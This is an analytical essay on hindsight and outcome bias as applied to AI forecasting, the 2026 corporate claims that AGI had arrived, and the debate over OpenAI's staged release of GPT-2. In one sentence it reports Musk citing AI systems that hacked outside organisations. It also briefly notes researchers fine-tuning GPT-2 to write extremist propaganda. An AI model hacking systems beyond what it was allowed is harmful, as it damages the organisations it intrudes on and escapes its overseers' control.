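Both reviews found that hindsight bias is larger for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. In the later review, it was smaller for real events and case histories, which are more like judgements about AI. The earlier review also found that the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 percent of people, depending on the circumstances, and possibly of none. That would matter in a close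 vote or a lawsuit, but most people would decide the same way without the bias.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original experiment and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60 when people were asked to ignore an outcome they already knew. The same team also replicated a related study from 1977, with 608 participants and an average d of 0.40, according to another entry in the catalogue, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

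The most detailed report of a failure to find the effect comes from Brazil. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) preregistered their plan, tested 431 people on the same task and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, covers nearly the same subject and may be part of the same project. Since most of the research does find the effect, the Brazilian result is a better reason to doubt the effect's size than its existence.

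### A bad forecast or a bad decision

People who know how a decision turned out can also misjudge the decision itself. Suppose two doctors recommend the same operation to two identical patients, and everyone agrees that it kills 2 percent of patients. One patient recovers and the other dies. Someone who insists that the death was easy to foresee shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts the 2 percent but still thinks the doctor whose patient died decided badly shows outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding could know. The standard reference is Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988).

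The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains why courts have to worry about both hindsight bias and outcome bias. Negligence law requires jurors to judge whether someone acted reasonably given what that person knew at the time, but jurors hear the case only because something went wrong. Hindsight bias makes the accident seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads jurors to assume that whoever caused it was careless.

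Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this could matter. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. Ice or loose boats could get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under the usual legal test, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability:

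$100,000 < probability of a flood × $1,000,000

The students therefore had to decide whether the yearly probability was above 10 percent. The evidence left room for disagreement because the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

Some students heard this evidence at a planning meeting before the first winter, and 24 percent of them wanted to hire the operator. The others heard the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57 percent of them said the city had been negligent in not hiring one.

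The experiment doesn't establish which bias was responsible. Students at the trial gave higher probabilities overall, which suggests hindsight bias. But among students who reached the same verdict, the estimates before and after the flood were almost the same. Some students may have decided first that the city was to blame and then chosen a number above 10 percent to match, which would be closer to outcome bias. People are also more inclined to assign blame at a trial than in a planning meeting. Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight bias was the main cause, but add that the error might partly lie in the earlier judgement, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the 57 percent were nearer the truth, although they had the unfair advantage of knowing about the flood.

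### When nothing happens

In the Duluth experiment, the city skipped a precaution and a disaster followed. Disputes about AI safety more often concern the reverse case, where a developer takes a precaution and nothing bad happens. Critics can then say that the danger was imaginary. The later argument over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 may be an example. The city's lawyer made a similar argument in one version of the Duluth trial, asking the jury to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter watching for floods that never came.

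A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such an outcome proves. Suppose a developer delays a new model because it thinks release carries a 5 percent chance of grave harm, while its critics put the chance at 1 percent. The developer eventually releases the model in full, and nothing happens. If the developer was right, there was a 95 percent chance of this quiet outcome, and if the critics were right, there was a 99 percent chance. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

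likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96

An observer who began by thinking both sides equally likely to be right should now give the developer a 49 percent chance of being right. After ten quiet releases with the same risk, that chance would fall to about 40 percent. It would take 56 quiet releases in a row to make the critics ten times as likely to be right as the developer. A single disaster would be much stronger evidence. It would be five times as likely if the developer were right, so it would raise the developer's chance from 50 to 83 percent.

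The difference between a 1 percent and a 5 percent risk can determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If the harm would be fifty times as bad as the delay, and the delay would prevent it, then delaying is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2 percent. The developer's estimate of 5 percent justifies the delay, while the critics' estimate of 1 percent does not. The fact that nothing went wrong barely helps to choose between them.

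If the precaution reduced the risk, the outcome may be even less informative. Suppose the developer thinks the delay cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, for example because others used the time to prepare, while the critics think it was 1 percent all along. Both expect a quiet outcome 99 percent of the time, so a quiet outcome is not evidence for either view. People also can't settle the question by waiting for 56 releases, because later models are more capable and may carry different risks.

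The experiments provide less evidence about how people judge cases where nothing happens than about how they judge disasters. In the Nixon study, memory was clearly biased for events that happened but only weakly, if at all, for events that did not. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may pay less attention to something that fails to occur. Critics who call an old warning foolish could be making the simpler mistake of treating the absence of a disaster as if it refuted an estimate of 5 percent risk.

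### Which remedies have worked

In the experiments that Kamin and Rachlinski review, warning people about hindsight bias, rewarding unbiased answers and asking people to try harder made little difference. Some experiments reduced the bias by making people state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported each possible outcome, but no method removed it completely.

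Kamin and Rachlinski tried a milder version that a court could easily use. The judge in their trial warned some jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. These instructions had no measurable effect. Of the jurors who heard them, 56 percent blamed the city, compared with 58 percent of those who did not. The jurors may not have done what the judge asked. In the experiments that worked, participants had to produce the reasons or facts themselves, so anyone who skipped that step would have been noticed.

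Listing alternatives plausibly helps because having to explain how things could have gone otherwise makes any single story less convincing. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, report that the bias is stronger when people can tell a simple, coherent story about why something happened. A surprising event can even produce more hindsight bias than an expected one if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. They also warn that new tools for visualising data may strengthen the bias. A graph that joins ten years of AI models with one smooth line could well have this effect, since it leaves out the other lines people might have drawn at the time.

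Listing reasons for other outcomes has reduced hindsight bias in some experiments. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Including such a list in a review is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but it does not guarantee that the review is free of hindsight bias.

Writing a forecast down also helps, because people can look it up instead of trying to remember it. Writing it down doesn't seem to improve their memory. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips, and their guesses about what they would have said showed much the same bias as the memories of students who had made forecasts. If a written forecast includes reasons, as Steinhardt's did, people can also check which evidence the forecaster thought important before the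 outcome made some of it stand out.

A dated forecast solves only part of the problem. Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three beliefs: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The forecast can disprove the first, but a forecaster can read their own 5 percent estimate and still believe that the event was inevitable and that they should have seen it coming. The forecast also doesn't prevent outcome bias, because people can agree on what it was and still condemn a decision for ending badly. To guard against that, the developer would also have to record in advance what risk would justify the precaution, so that reviewers can judge the decision by that standard.

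### Hindsight about AI

No study appears to have directly tested hindsight bias about AI progress. Researchers have found the bias in doctors, voters and managers, so professional experience is probably not enough to prevent it. But the size of the effect varies with the task, and people who work with AI may differ from students reading about a colonial war. They see new test results every few weeks, and many of them have argued in public about what to expect. This could help them remember their old views or give them a stronger motive to misremember them.

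The general finding is therefore a reason to ask for someone's original forecast, but it can't show that a particular expert is mistaken about the past. Some people who say they saw a development coming really did. For instance, anyone can check from Yudkowsky's published forecast that Olympiad gold surprised him less than it surprised Christiano.

Researchers could easily study the question directly by asking forecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Digest survey to recall their predictions without looking them up.

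## Claims that AGI has already arrived

In 2026, the heads of several technology companies announced that AGI, or something beyond it, had arrived. They had no agreed test for this, and some of them had said otherwise a few months earlier.

### The announcements of 2026

In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as AI that can start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. He asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, whether AI would be able to do this within five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that the company wouldn't have to keep its value. According to Fortune (2026), few AI researchers accept this definition, because building a company may not require the full range of human mental skills.

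Over the summer, executives talked more about the singularity, a supposed point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technology's development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was in its "foothills". Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, then wrote on X that it had arrived, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same a few weeks later, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. Huang disagreed with both, calling talk of the singularity "made up".

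Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman reportedly called the term AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term". At a preview of the model, he said he expected it to invent things that matter, which he described as "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch on 3 September. He told reporters that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He thought the company had reached AGI, but he left others to decide for themselves. His forecast of how people will date AGI was loose. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold could be the previous one, Astra or the next.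 Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he had once expected a single big moment, but now thought that AGI had come in bits and pieces.

On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He did not define AGI or mention that he had already announced its arrival in March.

More such claims followed in November, after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and again welcomed everyone to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The same day, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote more cautiously that "superintelligence is arriving," in a post quoted in News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*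 (2026).

### What the speakers had to gain

Huang's September post replied to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller heads Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus there. Nvidia had supplied the chips, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and expected another 400,000 of its processors to go into use. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) sets out these interests and notes that they don't make the claim false. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who runs the research that produced Astra, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

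Reaching AGI once had direct financial consequences for OpenAI. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, and reaching it would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. The two companies changed the deal in April 2026 so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). When Brockman later welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", the contract no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, concludes that the term has become a marketing term and doubts that there will be any single moment when everything changes.

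The announcements are good evidence of how executives use the term "AGI", but very weak evidence of how fast AI was improving. OpenAI launched both o1 and Astra with tables of test results, but only Astra's launch came with talk of AGI. Astra was six weeks ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that lead did not depend on what Brockman and Huang said.

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus had already argued, with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

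His own standard is a list of ten tasks he drew up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence of general ability. Forrester, a consulting firm, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Few people could do even one of these three, so the objection seems right if AGI means matching an ordinary person.

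In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with a long list of tests proposed over the decades. The paper found that nobody had tried some of these tests on Astra. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The paper also found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

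The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. If one model solves such a problem, another translates a novel and a third books a tennis court, that is weaker evidence for AGI than a single model that can do all three.

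ARC Prize, whose test supplied Astra's most striking score, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3, had already explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the test would not show that AGI exists, but that people could be confident AGI did not exist as long as the test was unsolved. By a strict reading, Astra has not met even this necessary condition, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the test in the standard setup, where Astra scored about 63 percent.

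The critics also have something at stake. Marcus has publicly bet on his ten tasks, and ARC Prize exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. But they published their standards, so anyone can check whether a system meets them.

### Opposite verdicts on the same system

People who define AGI differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same models, as happened with the language models of 2023. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that AGI was already here, because these models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He contrasts the first large language models, which were general but barely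 articulate, with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at a narrow task.

Also in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates breadth and performance separately. A general system at level 1, "emerging AGI", is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. At level 2, "competent AGI", it is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and at level 5 it outperforms everyone. They placed ChatGPT at level 1. In 2025, Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues published a ten-domain score that instead compares systems with a well-educated adult.

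| Standard | What it measures | Verdict on the models of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Ability to attempt an open-ended range of tasks | AGI |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | Breadth, with performance rated from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT: level 1, "emerging AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Match with a well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-4: 27 percent of the way |

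These three verdicts can differ even if everyone agrees about what the models could do, because the first standard requires only breadth, the second gives partial credit for it, and the third requires both breadth and skill.

The rule for combining scores also matters, because AI's abilities are so uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 95 percent in nine domains and 5 percent in the tenth. Its average is 86 percent, which sounds close to AGI. But if the definition requires at least 90 percent in every domain, the model fails, perhaps because it can't remember anything from one day to the next. If developers fix that weakness and the tenth score also reaches 95, the average rises by only 9 points, but the model now counts as AGI under the 90 percent rule.

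Real models have weaknesses of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by The Week, compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it doesn't keep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk's November post by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's example counts heavily against claims that AGI has arrived only if AGI has to cover physical skills, because it has almost no bearing on intellectual work.

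People can disagree about whether a system meets even an explicit definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed about 52 percent fewer actions per level than the median person who completed it, so it used experience more efficiently, though it used energy far less efficiently. A run of the test with these features cost roughly $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Joscha Bach, another researcher quoted by Musser, would also count training data. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do despite having read far less.

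### Why the date is hardest to see from close up

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares progress toward AGI to driving toward the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver who is far away doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins. Its boundary seems vague only when the driver gets close and has to decide whether a particular suburb counts. Similarly, the chess programs of 2007 were not AGI under any definition, and the choice of definition began to matter once systems met some definitions and failed others.

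Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't show by itself how close AI is to it. The comparison explains why disagreement grows near a boundary, but people could also disagree because companies have stretched the word for commercial reasons, or because "AGI" covers several milestones that are years apart.

People also change their standards when AI meets them. Musser describes how researchers redrew the line between machine and human after computers won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Critics call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is, but it can also be a reasonable response to new evidence. For example, people once assumed that only a broadly intelligent machine could play excellent chess, then learned that a narrow one could. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says that Turing's game tests "human gullibility rather than machine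 intelligence", which he thinks is partly why the bar for passing has kept moving.

ARC Prize was similarly surprised. Before it released ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a level, and it expected this gap to keep distinguishing AI from people. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement for the next version. It had said in advance what solving the current test would prove, so adding new tests doesn't necessarily move the goalposts.

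Some people conclude that we will be able to date AGI, or the singularity, only in hindsight. Seth argues that anyone on an exponential curve sees an impossibly steep rise ahead and a flat stretch behind. People can therefore feel they have reached a critical point wherever they are on the curve, so the feeling can't show where one is. Bostrom compares us to someone who falls into a black hole and crosses the point of no return without noticing. Physicists can calculate where that point is, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

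OpenAI's history shows that insiders can badly misjudge which step will matter. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022 and that staff were sure it would change the world. GPT-3.5 looked so poor by comparison that he couldn't imagine people wanting it, and OpenAI was paying about 200 testers to use a chatbot based on it. The company released that chatbot as ChatGPT in November, mainly to test its infrastructure before GPT-4 came out. Brockman calls his failure to foresee ChatGPT's success a prediction error.

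Later evidence can correct an error like that by showing what people did with a product, but it can't settle what "AGI" means. If future historians agree on a date, the reason may be that one definition has become standard, or that a memorable announcement is convenient to cite. Marcus doubts that anyone will look back on a single moment as the singularity.

### Whether a date would matter

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would have no immediate consequences of its own. In their view, a technology changes society as people adopt it and reorganise their work around it, which takes a long time however capable the technology is. The events of September 2026 fit their claim about immediate consequences. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities because the model had reached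 a "critical" level of skill at finding and exploiting unknown security flaws. Brockman's announcement that the AGI era had begun had no comparable effect.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also doubt that there will be one decisive moment, but they expect much larger effects. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that human-level AI may be more likely to cause a series of transformative changes across science and technology than a single great change. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could overlap: more scaling, new methods, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive self-improvement.

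Part of their argument rests on the falling cost of using AI. They multiply three yearly trends, better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms:

growth in effective compute = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

Genewein and colleagues round the yearly growth in available computing power down to a factor of 10, which would multiply it ten billion times over a decade. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the computing cost of a given task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. One kind of intellectual work after another could become cheap enough for almost anyone to buy, even if the best models stopped improving. The researchers accept that the trends may not last and that more advanced models may need far more computing power, which would slow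 the fall in costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that hospitals, courts and factories still have to adopt cheap AI. The two views differ mainly on how quickly that will happen, and the evidence is mixed. Brockman says that ChatGPT has a billion users less than four years after its release, which is extraordinarily fast adoption. But many of them may use it much as they used a search engine, which does not change how their work is organised.

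Neither view follows from the lack of a clear date alone, because a vague boundary can separate two very different things. A driver who can't say where the Bay Area begins will still notice that San Francisco is nothing like the Nevada desert. A world in which machines can do nearly all intellectual work could differ just as much from one in which they can't, even if historians never agree on whether the first AGI was Astra, the model before it or the one after.

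## The staged release of GPT-2 and the later dispute over it

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide how to release its language model GPT-2 before anyone knew how important a step toward ChatGPT it would be. The company thought that publishing the model might be dangerous, so it released it in stages over the next nine months. Six years later, OpenAI cited that decision as an example of the caution that comes from expecting AGI to arrive in a leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that nobody had been cautious for that reason. OpenAI publicly explained its reasoning at each stage, so we can compare both accounts with what it wrote at the time.

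### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was a larger version of the company's first GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

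The size of the advance depended on the measure, even within a single test. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63 percent right, only 4 points above the previous record. But its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99. GPT-2 also set records on several other tests without any training for them, though it was far behind the best systems at tasks such as translation and summarisation.

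OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, its training data, and its training code. It published a paper, the code for generating text, and a version with less than a tenth as many parameters. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but expected fewer of them to do so at first, which would give the field more time to discuss how to publish such work. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, without committing to release the model.

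### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI first described its plan as "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. It released the last version on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
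| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions privately with researchers studying the risks. In August, it named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

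In one group of readers at Cornell, 72 percent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist could. Cornell later measured, on a ten-point scale, how credible people found text from each version. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In November, OpenAI said that the small size of the last gain, 0.19 points compared with 0.65 for the one before, made it more willing to release the full model. This is a good example of judging a step in advance, because OpenAI compared the full model with one the public already had. But the score measures only how convincing a text is, and a spammer may care more about how cheaply a model can produce thousands of texts.

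The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detection software recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so only about 16 percent of the flagged articles will be machine-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the share rises to about 91 percent.

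OpenAI chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long review of large AI models, proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they report unflattering results. The Middlebury findings were unflattering, so there is no obvious sign of this problem with GPT-2.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of it happening. It said it could not know about every threat. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete test of a staged release.

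### What people said in 2019

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while other researchers could not examine it. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release GPT-2, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks.

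The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model. The essay left open whether OpenAI should have released it, but suggested that the case for release had received little careful thought. It also agreed with an earlier recommendation to involve people from many fields in judging how others might misuse AI.

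The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company's decision to withhold the model. People were already comparing GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made pictures easier to fake but had not caused a catastrophe. The essay replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Brundage later wrote that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He named none of them in the remarks Nolan quotes, so this claim rests on his recollection. Support from other AI developers is better documented. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, explicitly adopted similar staged releases in 2019, according to OpenAI's August update. AI21 Labs also published only a smaller version of its text generator. These groups had little to gain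 from advertising OpenAI's model, so they probably took the risk seriously, though they may also have wanted to avoid criticism for an immediate full release.

### OpenAI's explanation in 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If AGI arrived that way, the only way to prepare would be to practise by treating present systems more cautiously than their power seemed to require, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one.

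Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an earlier version of this passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. It differs from the current page in three places:

| Point | Version Mowshowitz quoted | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of caution | "disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| Reason for it | Expecting a leap "leads to" such caution | "safety lessons come from" such caution |
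| GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |

Nolan quoted the word "outsized" on 7 March, so OpenAI had probably revised the passage by then. The current page does not mention a revision.

Adding "initially" corrects an omission, since OpenAI eventually released the whole model. "Outsized" is somewhat milder than "disproportionate", which suggests poor judgement. The second change matters more. The earlier version presents caution only as a result of expecting a leap, while the current one also presents it as a way for the developer to learn. But OpenAI kept its main historical claim, that it was cautious about GPT-2 because it expected a leap.

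Both versions compare the caution with GPT-2's *apparent* power. A system can be more dangerous than it appears, so caution that seems excessive for its apparent power may be about right. Nolan took OpenAI to be conceding that its fears had been overblown and that some of its critics had been right. That is a natural reading, but OpenAI didn't say either of those things.

We can't estimate how often caution is right from GPT-2 alone. That would require many releases, chosen without regard to how they turned out, in which some developers waited and others did not. GPT-2 is more useful as an example of how descriptions of a decision change. OpenAI called the release an experiment in February 2019, a staged release in May and a test case in November. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* described it as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and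 let society adapt. By 2023, staged release had become a standard method that some researchers recommended, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2025, OpenAI presented its first staged release, that of GPT-2, as the product of a view it had since abandoned.

### Brundage's reply and the records of 2019

Brundage had been OpenAI's head of policy research and left the company by 2025. He praised most of the document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He said that no part of the release had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI now contrasted the release with its policy of iterative deployment, but Brundage considered it an example of that policy, because the company had published GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

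The records from 2019 support Brundage on OpenAI's stated reasons. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed fake news, impersonation and spam, all of which were possible with GPT-2 as it was, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. It called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of the previous model, predicted further improvement with more computing power and data, and said that concerns about publishing might grow over time. This sounds more like gradual progress than a leap.

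Staged release also assumes that abilities change somewhat gradually as models grow. OpenAI published a 774-million-parameter model partly to learn what people might do with one twice that size. If abilities could change completely between the two, the smaller model would be a poor guide to the larger one.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. In February 2019 the company said that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, and it hoped its experiment would help them. In November it wanted the release to be useful to developers of "future powerful models". It was clearly practising for systems more dangerous than GPT-2. But people who expect risks to grow steadily also have good reason to practise early, so we can't tell from this whether anyone expected a leap.

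Staff may have held beliefs they left out of the announcements. Seven people signed the original announcement, and at least two of them, Brundage and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had left by the time OpenAI wrote its new account. That account and Brundage's are both retrospective, so the experiments on hindsight are a reason to be careful with them. Each side also has an interest in its version. Brundage is defending his own work, since he signed the original announcement and is the first author listed on the May update. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from released products fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the company seemed to be preparing justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards.

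### Was the caution reasonable?

Much of the evidence about misuse, including the results from Cornell and Middlebury, arrived after OpenAI had decided to withhold the model. In February it had the model's output, a demonstration that GPT-2 could write product reviews with a chosen rating, and general concerns about online manipulation. A critic could fairly have called this thin evidence for breaking with the custom of publishing a model alongside its paper.

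But OpenAI could publish a withheld model at any time and could not withdraw one that people had already downloaded, which favours waiting when there is little evidence. GPT-2's mistakes were also less reassuring than they seemed, because a spammer who gets reasonable text from half of all attempts can discard the rest. A temporary delay therefore seems defensible given what OpenAI knew in February. OpenAI had better evidence for the later stages, and some of it supported more caution. In August, OpenAI said that studies of how readers responded to synthetic text had made it more careful about releasing models in general.

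OpenAI's posts gave no probability of serious misuse and did not specify what level of evidence would have stopped the next release. Nobody can therefore check OpenAI's judgement of the risk as precisely as Christiano's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Was it necessary, and what did it cost?

Mowshowitz writes that GPT-2's impact was "nothing", and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He sees the staged release as a sensible way to test whether the model was harmless. He thinks people will respond too late to future dangers if they conclude that OpenAI was foolish without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

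OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse can't settle whether the delay was necessary. For those nine months, the public had only the smaller versions and whatever other groups had built, so the finding is weak evidence of what an immediate release of the full model would have done. The lack of apparent harm after the full release in November is more relevant, but even a release that carried a low risk of serious harm would usually cause none. The delay may also have helped by giving researchers time to study detection and warn the public.

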